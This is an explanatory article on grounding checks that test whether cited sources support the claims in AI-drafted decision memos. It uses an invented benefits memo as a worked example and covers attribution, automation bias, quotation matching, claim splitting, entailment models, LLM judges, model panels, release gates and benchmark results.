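# Checking AI-written decision material against its sources before human review

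## What is a grounding check, and what is it meant to do before a person reviews?

A grounding check is an automatic test of whether the source cited for a statement supports that statement. Organisations run these checks on decision material, which is text that an AI system writes to inform a decision, such as a summary of a patient's record or a recommendation to grant or refuse a benefit. Usually, someone first gathers the documents and records that bear on the case, and a large language model then drafts the material from these sources, attaching citations to its factual statements. Next, the check compares each statement with the passage it cites and returns a verdict. Finally, a person reads the draft and decides whether to accept it.

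When a statement fails the check, the organisation can send the draft back to the model for rewriting or pass it to the reviewer with the doubtful statement marked. Either way, the check is meant to save the reviewer from comparing statements with passages, leaving time for the decision.

That comparison takes a lot of effort. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, studied people who verify details that an AI tool has extracted from documents. They describe the work as slow and mentally demanding, since the verifier often has to piece together several parts of a text or interpret what its author meant. A model can also draft memos far faster than anyone can read the files behind them, so memos pile up waiting for review. The reviewer is also usually held responsible for errors. Irons and colleagues note that publicised cases of professional misconduct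 by lawyers using AI tools led to policies that make the user responsible for the accuracy of the output, and that research and healthcare have similar practices.

Citations were supposed to help readers check AI-written material, but they help less than one might hope. Models sometimes cite documents that do not exist. More often the document is real, but the reader still has to search it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that citations in clinical tools tend to lead to a whole web page, paper or guideline section, where a busy clinician may never find the relevant sentence. The paper also cites earlier work in which readers took the mere presence of a citation as proof.

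Zhang and colleagues measured how often a genuine quotation supports the claim it is attached to. They gave fourteen models 222 synthetic clinical questions, along with relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model on this measure, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. An LLM judge (a large language model prompted to assess another model's output) assessed whether the quotations supported the claims, so the figures include any errors it made, although the researchers validated it against human judgement. Much of the shortfall came from quoting too little. When the researchers searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read for better quotations, the share of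 its claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore supported most of Opus 5's claims, but a clinician could not have known this from the original quotations alone.

### A benefits memo with four faults

The following case is invented. A benefits office pays a care allowance to people who cannot reliably walk 50 metres. One applicant's file holds three documents:

- S1, a home assessment from March, in which the assessor wrote that the applicant "walks up to 200 metres unaided on good days"
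- S2, payslips showing income of 1,450 a month
- S3, a letter from May, in which the applicant's doctor wrote that the applicant's mobility has worsened

An AI system drafts this memo for the officer who will decide:

> The applicant walks 200 metres unaided (S1). Monthly income is 1,450 (S1). The mobility test is not met. Refuse.

The opening sentence has lost a qualification. The assessor wrote "up to" and "on good days", and both are gone. Under a rule that turns on the word "reliably", those were the words that mattered most. This is a case of added or altered content: a statement that the sources do not contain, or that changes what they do contain. (Some papers call it a commission error, a term that means something else in research on human reviewers.)

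The income figure is correct, but its citation is wrong. The figure comes from the payslips in S2, while the citation points to S1, which describes how far someone can walk. An officer who opened S1 couldn't confirm the figure there.

The memo never mentions the May letter, which is the most recent evidence on the one thing the rule is about. This is an omission, meaning relevant information that the sources contain and the material leaves out.

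Finally, the conclusion does not follow from the evidence. Someone who can walk 200 metres on a good day may not manage 50 on a bad one, and the file does not show how many bad days there are. Even without the doctor's letter, the full wording of S1 would not support the conclusion that "the mobility test is not met". That conclusion could still be right, because the applicant may be able to walk 50 metres every day despite worsened mobility. The file does not settle this, so the sensible next step would be to ask the doctor how far the applicant can now walk, and how often.

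### What "supported" means

A claim is one checkable statement, and "Monthly income is 1,450" is a clear example. "The mobility test is not met" is harder to classify because it applies a rule to facts, and "Refuse" doesn't state a fact. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of a draft count as claims before comparing them with the sources. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to keep every sentence that contained at least one checkable clinical claim and set the rest aside.

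*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) sets out a framework for human judges called "attributable to identified sources", which is a common reference point for what "supported" means. The judge first decides whether a statement makes sense on its own, once the context has filled in its pronouns and other references. If it does, the judge considers whether an ordinary hearer would agree that "according to *P*, *s*", where *s* is the statement, made at time *t*, and *P* is the source. If the hearer would agree, the statement is attributable to that source.

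In the memo, "According to the March assessment, monthly income is 1,450" cites the wrong source, and citing the payslips instead corrects it. "According to the March assessment, the applicant walks 200 metres unaided" cites the right source, but someone who has read the assessment would want to add "on good days". The date also matters, because the memo puts a March finding in the present tense and the officer is reading it some time after the May letter arrived.

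A supported claim is one that a reader could accept from the cited source alone. This property is useful but weaker than truth, because the source itself may be wrong. If the assessor meant to write 20 metres in S1 but typed 200, a memo that copied S1 word for word would be fully supported and still false.

Anyone building a check also has to decide how much support is enough. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used could return four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported, or contradicted. Counting partial support as a pass raises Claude Opus 5's result from 37.1% to 97.7%. The walking sentence in the memo would probably be judged partially supported, since S1 mentions 200 metres and contains the word "unaided". A lenient check would therefore pass it, even though it leaves out three words on which the case may depend.

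Whoever sets up the check also has to decide what text to compare the claim with. A check limited to the cited document flags the income figure, while one that searches the whole file finds the payslips and passes the figure despite the wrong citation. An office that cares only whether its figures are right may prefer the wider search, but an officer who has to trace each figure back to its document needs the narrower one.

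Support is also only one of the things a reviewer might want to know about a memo. Four questions are easy to run together:

- Does the source exist? Looking it up in the file or a database settles this. All the memo's citations pass, since S1 is a real document in the file.
- Does the source support the claim? This is the grounding check's own question, and answering it takes a comparison of two texts. Some checks make the comparison with an entailment model, which is a model trained to classify whether one text follows from another, and others with an LLM judge. The income sentence fails, and so does the walking sentence if partial support is not enough.
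- Is the claim true? That depends on the world outside the file. The income figure is true if the payslips are genuine and up to date. Whether the applicant can walk 200 metres today is something the officer would have to find out.
- Is the recommendation right? To answer this the officer needs the rule, all the relevant evidence (the May letter included) and a sound step from one to the other.

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. The income claim is true and cites a real source, but that source does not support it. If the office rewrote the memo to quote S1 exactly and cite S2 for the income, both factual sentences would be supported, but the recommendation to refuse would be no better founded than before.

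Checks can miss unsupported claims, and they can also raise false alarms by flagging supported claims or faultless documents. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a check passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A check that passes every claim therefore scores 50%, however rare unsupported claims are.

### Automation bias

Human reviewers have weaknesses too, and the best documented is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without weighing other information enough. The idea comes from research on pilots in the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998), quoted in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx's *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People either follow wrong advice, which this literature calls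 a commission error, or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, which it calls an omission error (not to be confused with something a memo leaves out). Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a test of both. Eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, and half of the students had a monitoring aid. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. On six events the aid gave no alert, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for those without it. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

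The same students did better overall with the aid than without it, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events against 84. That is a fair argument for having an aid, and the argument for a grounding check is similar. The drawback is to be expected in cases the aid does not cover. For the benefits officer, the May letter is such a case. The memo has no statement about the letter, so a check that goes through the memo's statements has nothing to flag.

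Adding a check may reduce the number of errors that reviewers catch themselves. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns clinicians about prescribing errors, raises the concern that this extra layer of defence can weaken or replace clinicians' own efforts to find errors. Making the software more accurate only partly helps, because people rely more on automation that is usually right and are then less able to catch its failures. Telling reviewers to be careful does not seem to be enough either. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

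Reviewers can go wrong here in two ways, which probably need different remedies. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult contrary evidence that they could easily have looked at, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. An officer shows the weak form by accepting the memo without opening the file, and the strong form by reading the doctor's letter but still refusing because they assume the system took it into account. Putting the letter on the officer's screen would help with the weak form but might do little for the strong one.

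People can also trust a system too little. Jovchevski and colleagues describe algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes discount its advice even when it outperforms them. Reviewers could plausibly learn to ignore a check that raises many false alarms.

Most of this evidence comes from cockpits and clinics, with aids that gave short alerts or instructions. An AI-written memo is several paragraphs of confident prose, and it is reasonable to suspect that this makes the bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

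## How does a check decide whether a source supports a claim?

Most grounding checks run several tests in a row. Mechanical tests, such as looking up a document or searching it for a quotation, come first because they take little computation. They are reliable but cover only part of what the reviewer wants to know. A language model then handles the questions that depend on meaning, which are closer to the reviewer's own question, though its verdicts are easier to dispute.

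### Looking up the source

A look-up starts from a reference and ends with a match, a partial match or no record. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for people who mark computing dissertations, describes how to do one by hand. The marker tries the reference's web address or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) and searches the main scholarly indexes for the title. If a record turns up, the marker compares its authors, year and venue with those in the reference, because a fabricated reference may attach a real title to the wrong authors.

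Software can follow the same steps. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free tool that queries the database Crossref first and brings in two others, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, when the match is weak. Titles often differ in small ways, so the tool measures how alike they are. It uses the Levenshtein distance, lev(*a*, *b*), which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn text *a* into text *b*:

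similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 − lev(*a*, *b*) / (length of the longer text)

Identical titles score 1, or 100%. If the title matches well but the authors don't, the tool subtracts half the difference between 100 and the author score from the title score. A reference with a perfect title and no correct author therefore gets 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50, before further penalties.

When look-up tools fail, they usually do so by flagging genuine references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of these tools on 104 references. The most sensitive one caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 genuine ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty extraction of references from PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. A look-up tool cannot distinguish a genuine report that no database lists from an invented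 one.

A benefits office has a much easier task, since its sources sit in a case file with a known list of documents.

### Matching quotations

If the draft quotes its source, software can search the source for the quoted words. Zhang and colleagues accept a quotation that matches the cited section character for character, apart from differences in formatting and the use of ellipses. Before comparing the texts, the software converts both to lower case, makes quotation marks and dashes uniform, collapses extra spaces and removes reference markers, bullets and table markup. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the pieces on either side must all appear in the section in the same order. The software ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two pieces must remain.

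The test returns a pass or a fail, and repeating it gives the same result. Large models now pass this test easily. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, nearly all as exact matches, compared with 69.0% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

A genuine quotation can still mislead, and allowing ellipses makes this easier. Suppose a file says "The applicant is not able to walk unaided" and a draft quotes it as "The applicant is … able to walk unaided". Both pieces are long enough and appear in the file in the right order, so the quotation passes. An office that adopts this test might reasonably refuse ellipses, since few of the fourteen models used them and the strongest hardly did.

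Some systems use approximate matching instead. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that extracts tables of data from scientific papers. SCILIRE compares each table cell with the paper and shows the reviewer a graded signal of how strong the match is. The reviewer can also view the three paragraphs that best match the cell's wording.

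Graded matching tolerates harmless differences in wording, but changing even one character can substantially change the facts. If a draft misquoted the March assessment as "walks up to 20 metres unaided on good days", it would be missing only one character from the 43-character original, and the two would be about 98% similar by Abbonato's formula.

### Splitting the text into claims

Drafts mostly paraphrase their sources, and a single sentence may make several claims. A check that gives one verdict on a whole paragraph can easily pass it when one detail in ten is wrong, so many checks first split the text into individual claims. In the best-known early example, FActScore (2023), Sewon Min and colleagues broke model-written biographies into short "atomic facts" and reported the share that Wikipedia supported.

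Later methods do more to ensure that each piece makes sense on its own. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts a language model to decide whether a sentence contains anything verifiable, rewrite it to make sense out of context, work out how its parts relate, and only then split it. The model can also answer that the sentence contains no verifiable claim or cannot be rewritten to stand alone.

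The software must also work out which citation belongs to which claim. Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, and Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for long research reports written by AI systems, built a method for following citations backwards. In their example, one sentence gives the efficiency of a type of solar cell and cites a source. The next sentence explains the improvement and cites nothing. A language model identifies the earlier sentences on which the uncited one depends, and the uncited sentence inherits their citations:

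sources to check for *s* = citations in *s* ∪ citations in the earlier sentences that *s* depends on

(The symbol ∪ means the two sets are pooled.) An inherited citation is only a candidate, so the claim counts as supported only if the check finds that the source supports it.

Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a citation covers only the nearest claim before it. The choice of rule greatly changes the results for some models. GPT-4.1 mini tends to put all its citations at the end of an answer, so only 49.6% of its claims have a citation under the strict rule, compared with 86.3% if each citation can cover the five claims before it.

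Some claims have no source even after a backward search. Han and colleagues give the example of a sentence about solar panels surviving a hurricane, and their method excludes such sentences from verification. That may suit a benchmark that measures citation quality in other ways, but an officer reading a benefits memo especially needs to see uncited factual claims. Zhang and colleagues count such claims as failures.

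Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. The software may miss a claim, which then goes unchecked. With the settings Han and colleagues chose, a model found about 91% of the claims human annotators had marked. The software may also change a claim. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports that a manual inspection of 120 splits found faults in eleven: five shifted the meaning slightly, three left a sentence only partly divided, two contained an unresolved reference, such as a stray pronoun, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting these faults had little effect on the overall scores.

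That is reassuring about the average, but in a particular case the lost words may be the important ones. For example, a memo might accurately report the March assessment: "The applicant walks up to 200 metres unaided on good days." A careless split gives "The applicant walks up to 200 metres" and "The applicant walks unaided". Neither piece mentions good days, so a strict check could reject both, although the original sentence was accurate. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) keeps the split but scores each piece of evidence again against the full claim. This seems a sensible precaution wherever a decision depends on qualifications.

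### Entailment models and small trained checkers

Once the software has a claim and a passage, an entailment model can compare their meaning. It usually returns three probabilities: that the claim follows from the passage, contradicts it, or does neither. The check passes the claim if the first probability is above a threshold. Given the assessor's full sentence and the claim "The applicant walks 200 metres unaided", a good model should give "neither" the highest probability, because the claim is compatible with the sentence but goes further.

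Researchers first trained these models on pairs of short texts, and the models did poorly on whole documents. SummaC, which Philippe Laban and colleagues published in 2022, addressed this by comparing each sentence of a summary with each sentence of its document and keeping the best match. A method like this can fail when the evidence for a claim is spread across several sentences. For example, if one sentence in a letter names a drug and the next gives the dose, neither sentence alone supports a claim about both.

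In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett trained a small model specifically to judge whether a source supports a claim, using synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson write in *GauntletScore* (2026) that this model matched GPT-4, then among the strongest models. An organisation can run a small checker on its own computers at little cost, which is attractive for confidential files.

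Newer checkers have replaced SummaC and MiniCheck but work in much the same way. Hobbs and Hinson list Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, IBM's Granite Guardian and FactCG among the checkers that followed MiniCheck. In 2026 several companies released what they call decision models, which answer a question by assigning probabilities to a fixed set of possible answers instead of writing text. Five of them (Nimble, Clef, Decider, Jev and d1-ultra) lead the published results on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims paired with source documents.

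All of these checks return a number or a label, which makes them fast and easy to build into other software. But a reviewer told that a sentence has a 40% chance of being supported still has to find the unsupported word. The checks can also pass a long passage that is mostly right but contains an error. Hobbs and Hinson found that a checker tends to do this with a single wrong detail when it judges a whole summary at once.

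### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the claim, the evidence and written instructions, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. It needs no special training, so its verdict depends heavily on how the instructions are worded.

Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash as their judge. They gave it the clinical question, one claim sentence and the quotations attached to that sentence, and told it not to use outside knowledge. The judge could use the question to work out which patient a claim was about, but not as evidence for the claim.

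The judge first writes brief reasoning, then copies out the words in the quotation that support the claim, and finally gives its verdict. If the quotation contradicts the claim on even one point, the verdict is "contradicted", whatever else the quotation supports. When the judge can't decide between verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. The researchers sampled three judgements for each claim and took the majority verdict.

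If the quotation doesn't fully support a claim, the judge also classifies the problem. It mainly distinguishes claims that overstate a point in the quotation from claims that add a point the quotation doesn't mention. This helps with repairs because a drafting model can tone down an overstatement but may need another quotation to support an addition.

Judge models differ on how much support a claim needs. Of Claude Opus 5's claims that came with a genuine quotation, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 37.8% fully supported, GPT-5 mini 38.9% and Grok 4.3 29.6%. A judge can also be unreliable in ways its explanations don't reveal. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) tested a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano. Its verdicts were always well formed and plausibly explained, but it distinguished supported answers from unsupported ones only a little better than chance.

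### Fourteen models and 222 clinical questions

Zhang and colleagues' clinical experiment shows how these methods work together. A model wrote 222 questions, three about each of 74 subsections of the guidelines. In each set, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient. Another model selected the relevant guideline sections once, and all fourteen models answered from that selection, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison. The setting was favourable because every question came from a passage in the guidelines and so had an answer there.

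Each answer then went through four stages:

1. Software removes the citations and splits the answer into sentences, and a language model keeps the sentences that make a clinical claim.
2. Software looks for a citation that covers each claim.
3. The quotation test discards any quotation that isn't in the cited section.
4. The LLM judge decides how far the remaining quotations support the claim.

The researchers call the final score the certified claim rate:

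certified claim rate = (claims with at least one genuine quotation and full support from their genuine quotations) / (all claims)

The score is the percentage of all claims, cited or not, that are fully supported, so a model can't raise it by citing only its safest claims. Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1%, with 244 of its 658 claims fully supported.

The table shows the results for all fourteen models as percentages of each model's claims. The last column also includes claims for which a later search found better quotations.

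| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
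| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
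| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The best four models reached 72 to 78%. The three lowest-scoring models lost many claims before the judge saw them, because they left out citations or misquoted. Most of the other eleven models' failures came at the last step, nearly always because the judge found a claim only partially supported. For Claude Opus 5, the judge returned 399 verdicts of "partially supported", two of "not supported" and none of "contradicted".

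Part of the reason is that a sentence is fully supported only if the evidence covers every point it makes. If a sentence made four points and a quotation had an independent 80% chance of covering each one, it would cover all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A sentence in one of Claude Opus 5's answers advised counselling a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. Added details like this, which are missing from the quotation, account for 347 of the model's 401 shortfalls.

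Claude Opus 5 also writes long claims, more than half of them 35 words or more. Its quotations fully supported only 28.1% of these, compared with 59.3% of its claims under 25 words. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 72.1% of its long claims.

The prompt's wording, which an organisation could change in an afternoon, also seems to have contributed. The original prompt asked for a "short" quotation. When the researchers asked instead for a passage supporting every point in the claim, quotations became about a quarter longer, and the rate rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.6% for GPT-5 mini.

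Searching for better quotations made a larger difference, raising Claude Opus 5's rate from 37.1% to 85.1%. For each claim with an unsupported addition, DeepSeek V4 Flash received all the sections the answering model had read and had to copy out passages that supported the whole claim. The quotation test then confirmed that the passages were genuine. The search succeeded for 316 of Claude Opus 5's claims, bringing the total to 560 of 658. However, no second judge assessed whether the new passages were sufficient, so the 85.1% depends more on one model's judgment than the 37.1% does.

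The 37.1% is approximate. Two repeat runs gave rates of 43.4% and 43.2% for Claude Opus 5. Two of the paper's authors also labelled 70 claims by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% of the claims and the other on 89%, and in every disagreement the human gave the claim more credit. The judge may therefore have been slightly too strict, though that would not explain a gap of this size.

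A less obvious weakness of this design is that a short quotation can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose the drafting model had cited the words "200 metres unaided" to support the benefits memo's opening sentence, "The applicant walks 200 metres unaided". The sentence makes a checkable claim, it has a citation, and the quoted words appear exactly in S1. The judge then receives only the claim and those three words, which match almost perfectly, so it may well answer "fully supported". If it received the assessor's whole sentence, it should answer "partially supported".

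In the clinical experiment, short quotations mostly lowered the scores because they left out evidence, but here a short quotation would raise the score by leaving out a qualification. A simple remedy is to also give the judge the sentences around each quotation.

### Panels of models

Since judges differ, some systems combine answers from several. Zhang and colleagues took the majority of three answers from one judge, which evens out random variation but can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Correcting that kind of mistake requires a panel of different models.

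GauntletScore is a commercial example, sold by a company that Hobbs and Hinson founded. They keep its prompts, thresholds and choice of models secret, so outsiders can check its score on the benchmark but can't rerun the system. It takes a claim and a source document. A fast model first works out what kind of claim it is and what needs checking. The system then turns each part of the claim into a question with a fixed set of answers and asks models from different companies, which Hobbs and Hinson call readers. It stores every answer in a ledger, along with the reader that gave it and the source passage.

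A fixed formula based on Bayes' rule combines the answers. The odds that the source supports the claim start at 1 to 1, and each answer multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that answer would be if the claim were supported than if it were not. For example, two favourable answers with hypothetical ratios of 4 and 3 would give odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%. The system caps each ratio so that one very confident reader can't decide the result alone. It also counts evidence with a common origin only once. A claim holds only if all its parts hold.

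Two cheap readers judge every claim. Unless both find the claim supported with high confidence, the system calls a slower, more expensive third reader. It did this for about four in five claims in the benchmark run. A contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it, and a weighted vote settles remaining disagreements. The system then outputs a level such as "Confirmed" or "Probably true", along with the stored answers behind it. In the benchmark test, only "Confirmed" counted as supported.

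Asking about each part separately appears to help. On a set of news summaries, the system correctly judged 15 claims that one of the cheap readers got wrong on its own. Eight of those correct judgments depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time.

However, under the rule about contradictions, a correct objection doesn't count if only one reader raises it. The full system wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than its third reader did alone, but it also accepted more unsupported ones. Different readers may also make the same mistakes, and a vote among them would then only make the wrong answer look more certain.

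Hobbs and Hinson describe two alternatives to fixed formulas, both designed mainly to reduce cost. RAIM (2026) learns from data how to weigh the answers of ten small judges, and Jev-as-a-Judge (2026) sends a claim to a large model only when a cheaper model's answer has low confidence.

### From verdict to action

A verdict has no effect until someone decides how the software should respond to it. The software can pass the claim, flag it for the reviewer, send the whole document to a person to examine more closely, or block the document until someone corrects it.

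AGO, the quality gate that Zeloni and colleagues built at an Italian consulting firm, has an explicit rule for this. The firm uses it to decide whether a client may release a new version of a question-answering system, so it does not judge individual memos, but its rule for single test cases would carry over easily. The firm sets each check to one of three modes: observe, review or block. The outcome for a case is the first of these lines that applies:

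- **Not evaluable**, if the checks produced no results at all.
- **Block**, if a failed check is in block mode or on a fixed list of critical checks.
- **Manual review**, if any other failed check is in review mode.
- **Promote**, in all remaining cases.

A failed check in observe mode appears in the report but doesn't affect the outcome unless the failure is on the critical list. That list includes missing source text, a wrong source or version, and leaked personal data. These failures block a case even if someone has put the check in observe mode by mistake. When AGO combines the cases, one blocked case blocks the release, and one case that needs review or can't be evaluated prevents automatic promotion.

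Suppose the benefits office treated each claim in its memo as a case, listed the payslips as the expected source for income, and put its support check in review mode. The sentence about walking is only partly supported, so it would go to manual review. The sentence about income cites the wrong document, a critical failure that would block the memo. Once someone corrected that citation, the memo would go to the officer with the sentence about walking marked.

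Zeloni and colleagues' main principle, "no implicit pass", is that missing evidence never counts in a case's favour. A broken check doesn't count in its favour either. AGO's LLM judge is supposed to return a score between 0 and 1. If the answer isn't a number, or falls outside that range by more than 0.01, AGO records a failure and sends the case to a person. Replacing the answer with a zero would make a technical fault look like a terrible result, and moving it to the nearest valid score could turn the fault into a confident pass.

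The four-line rule can't guarantee this by itself, because it uses only the results it has. If one check crashed without recording a result and the others passed, the case would be promoted. The gate's builder therefore has to ensure that every check records a result, even when it times out.

AGO also limits what an LLM judge may do. The judge's verdicts start in review mode and can block a case only after the judge has performed well enough on human-labelled cases from the client's own field. Zeloni and colleagues recommend at least 100 such cases if the validation is to support decisions. If the firm changes the judge model, it has to repeat the test.

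An officer already reads every memo, so an office that adopts this rule for its memos has to decide what "manual review" adds. It could require the officer to open the cited passage for each flagged claim before accepting the memo.

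## How often are the checks right?

If an officer is to open the cited passage for every flag, enough of the flags must be right to justify the time. The checks must also miss few unsupported claims, or they won't protect the applicant. Developers compare grounding checks on both measures using LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark released in 2024 alongside the small checker MiniCheck.

### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

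Each item in the benchmark has a document, a claim and a human verdict on whether the document supports the claim. The test set has 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, expert annotators labelled them. Where a dataset used more than two grades, *MiniCheck* (2024) counted only full support as "supported".

The leaderboard score is the unweighted average of balanced accuracy on each of the eleven datasets, so WiCE, with 358 claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, with 16,371.

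In mid-November 2026 the best published average was about 79.5%, for a model called nimble-v4-max, and the next four systems were within a point of it. Hobbs and Hinson took these standings from the public leaderboard on 9 and 15 November. They report 79.51% for GauntletScore, their own panel of models, with a 95% interval of 78.5% to 80.5%, which makes the result a tie with nimble-v4-max. Their company sells GauntletScore, so they were testing their own product, but they froze the system before the test and ran each test claim only once.

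The top score has not changed much. *Bespoke MiniCheck*, an undated product page from Bespoke Labs, reports a score of 77.4% for a model that led the leaderboard when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a new competitor.

Results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The fourth column of this table gives the range for the six published systems with the highest averages.

| Dataset | What the claims come from | Unsupported claims (%) | Balanced accuracy, six leading systems (%) | Balanced accuracy, GauntletScore (%) |
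|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 20 | 59.0–60.6 | 60.0 |
| AggreFact-CNN | Longer news summaries | 10 | 63.9–67.8 | 76.5 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of dialogue | 24 | 72.4–75.3 | 74.7 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 27 | 71.4–78.6 | 77.5 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 49 | 75.5–78.6 | 75.0 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Model answers split for fact-checking | 76 | 77.0–80.8 | 80.9 |
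| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of meetings | 19 | 79.7–83.7 | 80.4 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 69 | 82.7–87.1 | 81.9 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 41 | 82.7–89.2 | 89.3 |
| RAGTruth | Answers written from retrieved documents | 8 | 87.0–90.5 | 87.8 |
| REVEAL | Steps in chains of reasoning | 77 | 88.6–91.6 | 90.6 |

The leading systems score about 90% on the easiest datasets and about 60% on ExpertQA, where passing every claim would score 50%. Longer sources also seem to be harder. One of the commercial models inside GauntletScore, called Reader A by Hobbs and Hinson, scored 80.2% when the source had fewer than 200 words and 74.7% when it had 800 or more.

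Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker makes. Reader A passed 89.1% of supported claims and caught 66.6% of unsupported ones. Reader B, a commercial model from another company, was almost identical at 88.4% and 66.3%. The full GauntletScore system passed 81.9% and caught 77.2%. Reader C, a general-purpose model that Hobbs and Hinson ran alone on a sample of 2,992 claims, was stricter again: it passed 79.7% and caught 79.5%. An office that mainly fears missed errors might prefer something like Reader C, but it would get about twice as many false alarms as with Reader A. (Each single model answered one question of Hobbs and Hinson's wording, so its maker might get more out of it.)

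The same checker can also perform very differently on different datasets. Reader A caught 84% of the unsupported claims in FactCheck-GPT and 37% of those in AggreFact-CNN, where a summary is typically right apart from one detail. An office can't assume either figure applies to its benefits memos without labelling some of them. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that checkers misjudge the factual accuracy of some AI systems more than others, so the drafting system whose drafts pass most often isn't necessarily the most accurate.

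Some of the apparent differences between checkers come from very few claims. AggreFact-CNN, where GauntletScore has its largest lead, has only 57 unsupported claims. GauntletScore caught 33 of them and Reader A caught 21. That dataset accounts for about half of GauntletScore's 1.66-point lead over Reader A in the overall average.

### Errors in the labels

Some benchmark labels are wrong, so a checker can be marked wrong for a correct answer. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong labels in 1,749 examples from fourteen benchmarks, including all eleven of LLM-AggreFact's datasets. Four language models judged each example. If any model disagreed with the human label, and three LLM judges found no fault in that model's reasoning, two of the researchers examined the example. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%), including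 one that depended on knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. An earlier paper, *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), estimated from a similar check that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in AggreFact, the source of two of LLM-AggreFact's datasets.

Some datasets had more bad labels than others. After the researchers corrected labels and removed ambiguous examples, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 in their AggreFact-CNN sample, from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample and from 50 to 31 in the TofuEval-MediaS sample. These were the three largest falls among LLM-AggreFact's datasets. The leading systems also do worst on these three datasets, which are at the top of the table above, so some of their apparent checking errors there may be labelling errors.

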